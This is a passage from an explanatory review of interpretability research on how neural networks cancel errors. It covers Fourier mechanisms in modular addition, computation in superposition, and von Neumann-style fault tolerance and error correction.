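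Random guessing would score 4.3%. The phases explain the pattern. If two neurons differ only in that one has phase φ and the other φ + π, their inputs are always equal and opposite. Their output weights are identical, because these use twice the phase and 2π is a full cycle. With a function that changes sign when its input does, such as x or x³, the two neurons cancel completely, including the signal. With |x| or x², which ignore the sign, they contribute equally. The ReLU is half x plus half |x|, so when phases cover the whole circle, the x part cancels and only the |x| part contributes. The same calculation with |x| gives false peaks about a third as high as the correct peak, compared with half for squaring, so the proposition slightly overstates the false peaks in the real network.

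This is good evidence for the mechanism, because few explanations would predict that x⁸ works and x³ fails. He and colleagues also built networks directly from the formula, with 128 neurons of equal strength, and varied how evenly the neurons covered the frequencies and phases. They measured the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct answer a higher probability, and would be 3.14 if all 23 answers had equal probability. With evenly spread phases, the average loss was 1.64 for one frequency, 0.60 for two, 0.029 for four, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for eight and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for all 11.

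In the other test, the networks used every frequency but drew the phases from only part of the circle.

| Range of phases | Loss | Share of the 2φ term that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4π | 4.82 | 76% |
| 0 to 0.8π | 0.002 | 23% |
| 0 to 1.2π | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 16% |
| 0 to 1.6π | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| 0 to 2π | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0% |

The narrowest range did worse than guessing because the neurons share most of their error. Surprisingly, a range of 1.6π did worse than 1.2π. The last column, calculated from the formula for evenly spaced phases, suggests that this is because doubled phases cancel fully when they complete a whole number of cycles, so a wider range can leave more error than a narrower one.

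The main network trained on all 529 questions, so its perfect accuracy doesn't show that it can answer new ones. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs and added weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights. The network first memorised the training pairs, and its accuracy on the held-out pairs reached about 70%. It reached this level only because addition is symmetric, so a network that has learned 3 + 7 can also answer 7 + 3. Weight decay then removed the surplus frequencies from each neuron, and accuracy on the held-out pairs rose towards 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

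### How training produces the waves

Any list of 23 weights is a constant plus a mixture of 11 waves, so a random neuron starts with every frequency at once. While the weights are small, the network gives all answers nearly the same probability, and He and colleagues show that each neuron then learns almost independently of the others. Within a neuron, each frequency also develops separately. Let D be the gap between twice its input phase and its output phase. The heights of its two waves grow at the rates

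dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D.

Training also pushes D towards zero. A frequency that starts with a small D soon grows quickly, and because the growth rates depend on the heights, its lead keeps widening until it dominates the neuron. He et al. liken this to a lottery because the random starting weights determine the winner.

Neurons start from different random values, which spreads them over the frequencies and phases. A follow-up paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), proves that in very wide networks the phases are uniform and independent. But nothing in this account makes one neuron adjust its phase to balance another's. With a finite number of independent phases, the errors don't cancel exactly, and the remaining error follows the square-root law. For 46 squaring neurons per frequency, the formula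 gives a typical error of about 18a in the gap between the correct answer and a false peak. The gap is 132a, so random phases would be good enough without the perfect balance that the proposition assumes.

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) reach similar conclusions from the statistics of the training data. For modular addition, these statistics amount to shifts around the cycle. Waves are the patterns that keep their frequency when shifted, so the network learns each frequency nearly separately.

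But training doesn't always make a neuron settle on a single wave. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that from some starting weights, a network with one ReLU neuron permanently stops activating, with its weights spread equally over all frequencies. The neuron can also stay active and memorise a single pair. Random starting weights have a nonzero probability of producing such failures. The result concerns a lone neuron trained without weight decay, so it doesn't contradict what He and colleagues observed in a wide network.

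The learning method also affects how many neurons take part, so the redundancy of such a network depends on its training as well as its task. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 and measured the first of two hidden layers, which had 256 neurons. With a standard method, the computation was about as spread out as if 154 neurons shared it equally, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. When they rescaled the learning signal to be equally strong for every neuron, it was as if 254 neurons shared the computation equally. Both networks computed with the same kind of waves, and their margins were within a few percent of each other, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6% with the rescaled signal.

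### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Researchers knew about the waves before they understood how the neurons' errors cancel. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed small transformers trained on modular addition and found three to eight frequencies in each. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) summarises the account that followed. For each frequency, the transformer places the two numbers as points on a circle and adds their angles, as you would add hours on a clock face. Adding angles this way requires multiplication, which Nanda and colleagues attributed to the attention layer.

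Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm the clock and described an alternative, the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies either in the direction of half the sum or directly opposite, an ambiguity that squaring or a similar operation can remove. But when the two points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Its distance from the centre is |cos(ω(x − y)/2)|, and the square of this is the factor that weakens neurons in the modulo-23 network and creates its false peaks. He and colleagues credit Zhong and colleagues with identifying this weakness.

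McCracken and colleagues dispute that the two algorithms show that networks trained on the same task can find quite different solutions. They fitted waves to neurons in many networks of both types and found that first-layer neurons almost always have the same simple form, a wave in one number plus a wave in the other. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues find pizza-like neurons in the first layer of both types and clock-like combinations in later layers. These results are persuasive about the first layer, but whether the networks as a whole run the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail the description of an algorithm can leave out.

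McCracken and colleagues describe the network's method as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone leaves many candidates, but only 10 fits both. A prime such as 23 can't be factored this way, but a frequency still narrows down the answer. A neuron with frequency 5 responds similarly to 0, 9 and 14, and a neuron with another frequency groups the numbers differently. The correct answer is the one that fits well at every frequency.

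This view also explains how a network can work with only a few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues consider the sum of the signal waves alone, with randomly chosen frequencies. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to lead every other by a given fraction of its own height grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For a lead of at least a tenth, with 90% probability, their formula requires 4 frequencies when the modulus is 23 and 7 when it is 1,009, even though the number available rises from 11 to 504. In their experiments, the number of frequencies learned also grew roughly logarithmically.

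The network of He and colleagues nevertheless uses all 11 frequencies, as do other networks with one hidden layer that receive each number as a separate input. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer, or letting the network learn its own vectors for the numbers, makes it use far fewer frequencies. They don't know why. The extra frequencies are redundant for getting the answer right, but using all of them together gives the largest possible margin.

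Their theorem leaves out the 2φ and 4φ errors, and they call the number of neurons needed per frequency an open question. For squaring neurons of equal strength, the cancellation argument gives a minimum of three. Covering all 11 frequencies would then take 33 neurons, about a fifteenth of the number He and colleagues used.

### What is special about this task

Modular addition has a symmetry that most tasks lack. Adding 1 to either number moves the correct answer one step around the cycle, whatever the numbers are. One formula therefore covers all 529 questions, with no exceptions to memorise. The symmetry also makes each neuron's error a wave with a phase, so the errors cancel when the phases are evenly spread.

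The follow-up by He and colleagues tests how far this extends by replacing addition with the operations of other mathematical groups, which have a similar structure. When the order of the two inputs doesn't matter, much the same mechanism appears, including false peaks where an input is combined with itself. If the group has an even number of elements, some waves only alternate between +1 and −1, so for those waves a neuron can have only one of two signs instead of any phase in a continuous range. The proof that neurons spread out evenly doesn't cover these groups.

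They also trained a network on a group of 21 elements in which the order of combining elements matters. The network reached 100% accuracy, and each neuron again specialised in one basic pattern, described here by matrices instead of a single wave. They prove that neurons specialise for groups like this, but rely on experiments to show that the combined answer is right.

All of these tasks have a symmetry that researchers can use to work out which patterns to look for. Recalling a fact, such as that the Colosseum is in Rome, has no such symmetry. Components of a language model may still make different errors that largely cancel, but researchers can't derive those errors from the task and have to measure them.

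## Can the same neurons serve many noisy computations at once?

All 512 neurons of the network that adds modulo 23 work on a single task. A language model must compute a huge number of different things with a limited number of neurons. For example, it has to treat "Marie Curie" differently from "Marie Antoinette" and "Pierre Curie", so something in it has to respond to "Marie" and "Curie" together. Such a response computes a logical AND of two features, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

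The simplest solution uses one neuron for each pair of inputs. Suppose each input is 1 when its feature is present ("on") and 0 when it is absent. A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y − 1) then outputs 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. It makes no errors, but 100 inputs would need 4,950 such neurons, and a million inputs would need about 500 billion. Nearly all of them would be idle at any moment. If three of the 100 inputs are on, three neurons output 1 and the other 4,947 output 0.

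A network that is short of neurons can avoid this waste by using each neuron for many pairs and many neurons for each pair. Each neuron is then a noisy signal for any one pair, because it also responds to the others. But if the inputs are sparse, meaning that few are on at once, this interference can be small enough to average out across neurons.

### Reading a pair from random subsets

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) shows how one layer can compute whether both inputs are on for every pair of m inputs, when at most s inputs are on at once. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It therefore fires when at least two inputs in its subset are on, but its output doesn't show which ones. We can find out whether a particular pair is on by averaging the outputs of the neurons that read both of its inputs.

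Suppose a network has 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and each neuron reads any given input with probability 0.1. Each neuron then reads about 10 inputs and serves about 50 pairs of inputs, and each pair has about 10 neurons that read both members. Suppose also that inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on.

- The neurons for the pair 1 and 2 output 1 each, or 2 if they also read input 3. About one in ten does, so the average is about 1.1.
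- For the pair 1 and 4, only one member is on. Its neurons output 0 unless they also read input 2 or 3, and the average is about 0.2.
- For the pair 4 and 5, a neuron fires only if it also reads at least two of the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The average is about 0.03.

The correct values are 1, 0 and 0, so a cutoff between 0.2 and 1.1 would usually give the right answer for all three.

Averaging the ten neurons in this construction reduces the error because most of them are right and only a few are too high. The errors don't cancel each other, since other active inputs can only raise a neuron's output.

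Hänni and colleagues choose the probability that a neuron reads an input so that enough neurons read every pair but few of them pick up a third active input. With d neurons, they set this probability to (log m)²/√d, which gives each pair about (log m)⁴ neurons whatever d is. Adding neurons therefore keeps the group that reads a pair the same size but lets each neuron read fewer inputs, so fewer neurons in the group are wrong. The paper's bound on the error shrinks as 1/√d, so halving it takes four times as many neurons, as in the square-root law, but for a different reason.

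### How many neurons this takes

The number of neurons needed depends on how the inputs reach the layer. If every input has its own dimension, the method of Hänni and colleagues needs a number proportional to (log m)⁸/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed. This number grows very slowly with m but starts out large. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion when m is a million. Before dividing by ε², that is about a twentieth of the number needed with one neuron per pair.

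In a language model, the inputs would probably be in superposition themselves, as m nearly perpendicular directions in a space of d dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, reading an input that is off gives a small error instead of 0, typically about 1/√d in size and either positive or negative. A neuron that reads each input with probability about 1/√d reads about m/√d of them. By the square-root law, its total error is about

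(1/√d) × √(m/√d) = √m / d^(3/4).

This stays small only if d is larger than m^(2/3). For a million inputs, that means more than 10,000 neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues need this condition when later layers build on the results and errors must be cleaned up between layers. For a single layer with overlapping inputs, they state a lower requirement of about √m neurons.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a lower bound on the number of neurons needed. In its version of the problem, one architecture must be able to produce any ordered list of m′ pairs once its weights are set. The same m′ pairs can be ordered in m′! ways, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m′!) bits, which grows as m′ log m′. A layer of d neurons that feeds another of the same size has d² weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits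 per weight are fixed, d must grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′). This bound holds for any activation function, even if the network may be wrong on a fixed share, below half, of the inputs that test it.

Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that nearly reaches this limit, with about √m′ × log m′ neurons in a fixed number of layers. For inputs that appear in few of the requested pairs, each pair has its own random set of neurons, and both inputs connect to that set. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each input has its own random set, and a pair uses the neurons that its two inputs' sets share. Adler and Shavit's network is exact when at most two inputs are active, but the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the number of active inputs.

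The lower bound is compatible with the single-layer result because, as Shi and colleagues explain, the two concern different tasks. All pairs of m inputs make about m²/2 outputs, for which the bound would require more than 0.7m neurons, yet Hänni and colleagues use far fewer when m is large enough. They can do so because computing every pair is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The choice of pair happens in the readout, whose weights Hänni and colleagues don't count.

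Adler and Shavit's bound implies that d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d features, so doubling the neurons roughly quadruples the limit. The number of sparse features that a layer can store grows much faster, roughly squaring when the number of dimensions doubles. A network could therefore run out of neurons for computing new features long before it runs out of room to store them.

### The circuit that training finds

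A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may find different ones. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 1,000 neurons on the same task, using 100 inputs with exactly three on at a time. A linear readout, trained together with the neurons, had to output the AND of every pair of inputs.

Every neuron receives every input and contributes to every output, so the network didn't learn small random subsets. Each neuron's input weights take two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. About three quarters of the weights are positive, and their pattern seems random.

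For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes according to their weights for the two inputs. Class A has the positive weight for both, B1 for the first only, B2 for the second only, and C has the negative weight for both. Of 1,000 neurons, about 560 are in A, 190 in B1, 190 in B2 and 60 in C. (The paper gives C the same share as B1, which seems to be a misprint for the square of one quarter.) With a constant of 0.05 added before the ReLU and all other inputs off, the classes respond as follows.

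| Class | Both inputs off | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout, 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination in the last row is exactly AND, although no class computes AND by itself. A's activity rises by 0.1 for each input that is on. B1 is most active when only the first input is on, B2 when only the second is on, and C is active only when both are off.

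The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, A + C − B1 − B2 would be zero in every column, because each input's weights would cancel. When both inputs are on, the ReLU raises C from −0.45 to 0 and each B class from −0.10 to 0. This raises the sum from 0 to 0.45 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.25, which the readout multiplies by 4 to give 1.

A different readout can give other functions from the same four classes without changing the neurons. For example, adding B1 and B2, subtracting twice C, and multiplying the result by 20/3 gives XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is on.

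### Why the interference cancels

The truth table leaves out the other active inputs, which shift each neuron by 0.1 or −0.25. These shifts are as large as the differences between the classes, so a single neuron's output gives very little information about the pair.

However, the noise averages to zero when the correct answer is 0. If the second input is off, its weights make no difference, so A neurons respond like B1 neurons, and B2 neurons like C neurons. The readout subtracts B1 from A and B2 from C, which cancels the average effect of the other inputs. The remaining noise is random and arises because the groups happen to have different weights for those inputs.

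Newgas estimates that the variance of this remaining error is of order s²/d. Each active input outside the pair adds a random weight to each neuron, so the variance of one neuron's noise is proportional to s. As the noise grows, the four classes become harder to tell apart, so the readout has to multiply their differences by about √s, which multiplies the variance by another factor of s. Averaging over the neurons then divides the variance by d. For the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues, Newgas estimates a variance of s/(√d (log m)²), which falls more slowly as neurons are added.

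By these formulas, the dense circuit is better when s is below √d/(log m)². For Newgas's network, that limit is about 1.5 (using natural logarithms), but three inputs were on. Since the formulas leave out constants, they don't explain the result at this size. We can compare the circuits more directly by calculating the readings for 1,000 neurons, using the typical weights above for the dense circuit and the earlier probability of 0.1 for the sparse one. The numbers after ± are standard deviations.

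| Members of the pair that are on | Correct reading | Sparse circuit | Dense circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.10 ± 0.09 | 1.05 ± 0.03 |
| One | 0 | 0.20 ± 0.13 | 0.00 ± 0.06 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.12 |

The dense circuit is more accurate when at least one member of a pair is on, and less accurate when neither is. Newgas's training gave equal weight to the three cases (both on, one on and neither on), and with that weighting the dense circuit's mean squared error is about a quarter of the sparse circuit's. But neither member is on in 4,656 of the 4,950 pairs, so if every pair counted equally, the sparse circuit would have about half the dense circuit's error. Neither circuit is tuned in this comparison, but it suggests that the dense solution results partly from how the training weighted errors.

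Weight decay also favours dense circuits. It penalises the square of each weight, so ten weights of 0.1 incur a tenth of the penalty of one weight of 1. This may be why Newgas found the same dense design even in networks with enough neurons to give every pair its own neuron.

Deleting a neuron from the idealised dense circuit would shift any one reading by at most about 0.02, but it could shift the readings of all 4,950 pairs. Training increasingly settled on worse solutions when ten or more of the 100 inputs were on, especially if there were no more neurons than inputs. Some of these solutions did not compute an AND, and their output for a pair was roughly 0.4 times the number of its inputs that were on.

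### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

Researchers have disagreed about whether another small network shares its neurons in this way. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. Each input was usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. Since a neuron can compute one of these functions exactly, the network could compute 50 and ignore the rest. This would give an average squared error of 0.0833 per function, adjusted for how often inputs are active. The trained network had a lower error, so it seemed to be computing more than 50 functions.

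Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. Braun's network first placed the 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. It also had a residual connection, which carried the inputs past the neurons and added them to the output. Because the random directions overlapped slightly, each input leaked into the outputs of the others. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the neurons were in effect learning

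y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M describes the leakage. The neurons could therefore reduce the error by fitting Mx, without computing more of the ReLU functions.

Several experiments support this. The network did no better than the obvious solution when M was set to zero. A network trained with leakage also lost its advantage as soon as training continued without leakage. The advantage grew as M increased, up to a point, and the neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 strongest directions of M. Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs. Bhagat and colleagues also couldn't fully explain the trained network, because weights they built from M alone beat the obvious solution but didn't perform as well as the trained ones. Still, it is hard to reconcile the original interpretation with the fact that the advantage disappears when M is zero.

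In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* that a different measure of error does make the network share its neurons. They removed the residual connection, which left ReLU(x) as the only target, and replaced the usual mean squared error (L² loss) with the mean fourth power of the error (L⁴ loss). Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the dispute is partly researchers revising their own work.

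The fourth power gives large errors much more weight than squaring does. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so the L² loss is lower when the network gets one function right and the other wrong. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.82, so the L⁴ loss is lower when the error is spread across both functions.

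Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how evenly the error is spread across the 100 functions by dividing the standard deviation of the functions' errors by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is 1 if half the functions have no error and the other half have the same error.

| Loss | Coefficient of variation | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| L² | 0.999 | 50 functions computed, 50 ignored |
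| L⁴ | 0.031 | Similar error on all 100 |
| All tested exponents above 2 (2.5 to 8) | 0.028 to 0.046 | Similar error on all 100 |

These values changed by at most 0.003 between runs with different random starting weights. The obvious solution's L⁴ loss was about 28 times the trained network's, so the trained network was clearly computing more than half of the functions. An error spread evenly across the functions would not be enough to show sharing, because a network that ignored all 100 functions would have one too.

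The weights show that each function uses five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one function to the neurons of another that used the same number. In every pair they tested, the second function then had the largest output. The combination of active neurons therefore identifies the function, much as in the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues. But an active function also leaks into the outputs of others through the neurons they share. The network limits this leakage by shrinking every output to about 81% of its correct value.

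A separate group also found that the loss matters. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks and compared the interference between features with the theoretical minimum for networks of the same size. Interference was 19 to 32 times the minimum with the L² loss and within 0.02% of the minimum with L⁴. However, features placed in random directions also come very close to the minimum, so low interference is not evidence that training produced a special arrangement.

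The evidence that L⁴ training produces shared computation in the 50-neuron network is strong, because it includes the weights and an intervention as well as the loss. But L⁴ training isn't always needed, since Newgas's network learned to share its neurons on a different task with ordinary squared error.

### From small networks to language models

Together, these results show that one layer can compute many more functions than it has neurons, and that ordinary training can find such solutions, but they don't show that language models do the same. The constructions assume that features are either on or off and that only a few are on at once. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. Language models also aren't trained on an L⁴ loss, and their tasks don't depend equally on every pair of inputs.

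In *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a small network on a task a little closer to a language model's. The network had to give equal probability to a few listed tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its width. Each token gets its own small set of positions, and the network marks every position that belongs to a listed token. A token scores highest if all its positions are marked. Occasionally the listed tokens together cover all the positions of an unlisted token, which then gets about as much probability as they do. The network is therefore almost exactly right most of the time and occasionally includes a wrong token, rather than making a small error on every input. Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use this method.

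*Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* studies a task similar to recalling facts, in which a network must recognise valid pairs of first and last names. It gives a design that solves the task with shared neurons, but a trained network only partly used that design.

Researchers can also easily mistake a computation they can read from a network for one the network uses. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable. The readout adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign and subtracts the rest, the same pattern as A + C − B1 − B2. Newgas confirmed that a network with its first layer frozen at random values learns a similar readout, and found that the two-valued weights reduce the error only by a constant factor. So even if researchers can read "Marie" AND "Curie"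 from a language model's neurons, the model might never have learned to compute it, and its later layers might not depend on it. Ablation or activation patching could test whether the model uses it.

If language models do contain dense circuits like Newgas's, looking for the few neurons that compute a given AND would fail, because every neuron in the circuit contributes to it. A language model would also have to use the results in later layers. An error of 0.1 does little harm when a readout only has to distinguish 0 from 1, but the next layer would receive that error as part of its input.

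## What stops noise from building up from layer to layer?

Errors that pass from one layer to the next can die out, or grow until they exceed any margin at the output. Suppose every layer adds a new error of 0.01 and multiplies the error it receives by a factor g. If g is 1, the error reaches 0.3 after 30 layers. If g is 1.2, it reaches 11.8. If g is 0.5, it never exceeds 0.02, however deep the network is.

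Averaging across a layer's components reduces the new error in that layer but does little about error from earlier layers, because the components share it. A linear layer can't remove this inherited error either. If 0 means a feature is off and 1 means it is on, a linear layer that halves an error of 0.2 also halves the gap between off and on. The network needs a nonlinear step that moves values near 0 towards 0 and values near 1 towards 1.

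Hänni and colleagues show that a feature can be readable and still be useless to the next layer. Suppose a linear readout always gives a higher value when a feature is present than when it is absent, but sometimes only slightly higher. They prove that for two such features, there may be no layer of neurons that would let a linear readout separate the inputs that have both from the rest. They therefore use a stricter definition, in which every reading must be within a small error of 0 or 1 on every input.

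### Votes among faulty gates

Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics* (1956) studied how errors build up in machines whose parts fail at random. One of his examples is a neuron that remembers a bit by feeding its output back into its input. If it flips the bit with probability ε at each step, the chance that the bit is still right after s steps is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. With ε at 1%, this falls to 57% after 100 steps. Von Neumann stressed that the output becomes irrelevant, since it no longer depends on what the neuron was meant to remember, and that this is a bigger problem than the output being wrong.

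His remedy was to run three copies of a machine and pass on the majority's result. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The gate that takes the vote can also fail, with probability ε, and it then outputs the opposite of the majority. The result is wrong if the majority is right and the gate fails, or if the majority is wrong and the gate works. The new error probability is therefore

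η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Three independent results of this kind can go into another vote, and so on. Starting from an error probability of 30%, the formula gives:

| Rounds of voting | Gates fail 1% of the time | 8% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 22.2% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 22.2% | 35.3% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 18.6% | 37.1% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 13.5% | 40.0% |
| Limit | 1.03% | 10.7% | 50% |

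The limit is never below ε, because the last gate can always fail, but it must be below 50% for the output to be better than chance. If the error probability is just under one half, a vote among three multiplies the small lead over chance by 1.5, and the gate's own failures multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The lead grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, so ε must be below 1/6, or about 17%. Above that, each round of voting destroys more information than it restores, and extra copies don't help.

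Voting doesn't compute anything, so a circuit also needs gates that do. A computing gate's three inputs may differ even when all are correct, so the gate can't use their agreement to correct errors, and its error probability can be as high as ε + 3η. Von Neumann alternated computing steps with votes, but his proof that this works covers only ε below 0.73%. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, showed that the exact limit for three-input gates is nevertheless 1/6. Their result covers formulas, circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate.

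The limit depends on the type of gate. A NAND gate has two inputs and outputs 0 only if both are 1. Evans and Pippenger (1998) proved that formulas of NAND gates can compute reliably if ε is below (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. Above that, they can reliably compute only functions that depend on at most one input. This is because the difference between a 0 and a 1 survives a long chain of gates only if (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε) is greater than ¾. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, extended the limit to formulas that use any mixture of two-input gates.

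Gates with more inputs tolerate much more noise. Unger cites a formula by Evans and Schulman for gates with any odd number of inputs, which gives a threshold of 1/6 for three inputs and about 44% for 101. Artificial neurons often have thousands of inputs, which could give them plenty of room for error if they failed independently, as these thresholds assume.

They also assume that every gate fails with a probability of exactly ε. Unger (2010) called this somewhat unsatisfactory, since a manufacturer would have to make every gate fail at exactly the same rate. The assumption matters because the best constructions depend on errors that cancel. Evans and Pippenger point out that if some gates failed less often than expected, their formulas could give more wrong answers on certain inputs. If ε is only an upper limit on the failure rate, three-input gates are known to work up to about 8.4%, and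 Hajek and Weller could say only that the true threshold is between that and 1/6 (about 16.7%).

### Bundles of wires

Tripling the number of gates at every step soon becomes impossible. For a calculation of 160 consecutive steps, von Neumann calculated that this would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, more than his estimate of the number of electrons in the universe.

His alternative was to carry each message on a bundle of N wires. In his main example, a bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. The machine computes on bundles wire by wire, which can increase the share of wrong wires. Suppose three bundles of five wires go into five majority gates. Two bundles carry a "yes" with four active wires each, and the third carries a "no" with none. If the two inactive wires in the "yes" bundles are in different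 positions, only three of the five gates output a "yes", so the share of wrong wires doubles from 20% in each "yes" bundle to 40% in the output.

Each computing step therefore needs a restoring step after it. The restoring step splits every wire into three, shuffles all the copies, and feeds them in threes to majority gates. If a share α of the wires was active before, a share of about 3α² − 2α³ is active afterwards. A bundle with 90% of its wires active goes to 97.2% after one restoring step and 99.8% after two. A bundle with 10% active falls to 2.8% and then 0.2%.

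The shuffle is essential because without it, the three copies of one wire could go to the same gate. The copies would always agree, so the gate would correct nothing. Von Neumann assumed that most complicated rearrangements would mix the wires well enough, and he warned that a machine without a shuffle can perpetuate its mistakes.

For NAND gates, von Neumann's method requires ε to be below 1.07%. With gates that fail 0.5% of the time, a step on bundles of 1,000 wires malfunctions with a probability of about 3%. With 10,000 wires, this falls to about 3 in 10 billion. Individual wires still go wrong just as often, but it is extremely unlikely that enough of them do so at once to push a bundle out of its range. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 wires per bundle to run eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical for the technology of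 his day but not unreasonable for the brain, although he doubted that the brain follows such a rigid plan.

### Noise in quantities

A neuron's output can be slightly too high or too low, unlike the output of von Neumann's gates, which is either right or wrong. Averaging copies of a neuron's output always leaves some noise, because of the square-root law, and this noise passes to the next layer. In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022) solved this problem with a code found in the mammalian brain.

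Grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex, fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. Different groups of grid cells have different spacings. In one dimension, a group with a spacing of 7 responds the same way at positions 3, 10 and 17, so its activity gives only the phase, which is the position within a cycle of 7. Several groups together can identify the animal's position.

To decode the phases, a network gives each candidate position x the score

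cos(2π(x/λ₁ − φ₁)) + cos(2π(x/λ₂ − φ₂)) + … ,

where λ is the spacing of a group and φ is its phase. At the true position, every cosine is close to 1. Elsewhere the cosines have mixed signs and largely cancel, much as they do in the network that adds modulo 23. Noise lowers the peak by a constant factor, but as groups are added, the peak still outgrows the random variation. As a result, the number of groups needed grows only with the logarithm of the required reliability. If a network needs a certain number of groups for one error in a thousand, it needs about twice as many for one in a million.

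The decoder then sets the neuron for the winning position to 1 and the rest to 0, and an encoder turns that position into fresh phases for the next step. Choosing a winner discards the accumulated noise completely, which averaging cannot do. The neurons that decode and encode are also noisy, so there is again a sharp threshold. With 10 groups and 3,000 copies of each, Zlokapa and colleagues estimate that the network can tolerate noise of about 1.4 and the failure of 70% of connections. For real neurons, they put the noise at about 0.5 and the failure rate at about 50%. By these estimates, the code would be good enough for reliable computation, but nobody has shown that the brain uses it for that.

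### Restoring the signal in a deterministic network

Trained networks on ordinary hardware don't have random faults of this kind, but interference between features can build up in a similar way. Two ReLU neurons are enough to clean up one feature:

ReLU(2x − ½) − ReLU(2x − 3/2).

This step turns every value below ¼ into exactly 0 and every value above ¾ into exactly 1. Values in between move away from ½, so repeating the step turns 0.4 into 0.3, then 0.1, then 0. Like von Neumann's restoring step, it has two stable values with a dividing line between them.

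Correcting errors in each feature separately would take two neurons per feature, but a network in superposition has fewer neurons than features, so it has to use shared neurons for error correction too. Adler and Shavit's construction is exact and passes on no error, so any number of steps can be chained. They note that an earlier single-layer method accumulates error and can't be extended this way. Hänni and colleagues instead insert layers that reduce the error. If only a few features are active at every stage, a network of width d can then imitate a logical circuit about d^1.5 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors, through a very large number of layers. For a width of 1,000, that is roughly 32,000 features.

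To see where the errors come from, suppose we pack T small networks, each d neurons wide, into a large network whose layers have D neurons, and only z of the small networks are active on any input. Each neuron in a small network uses several neurons in the large one, which it shares with neurons from other small networks.

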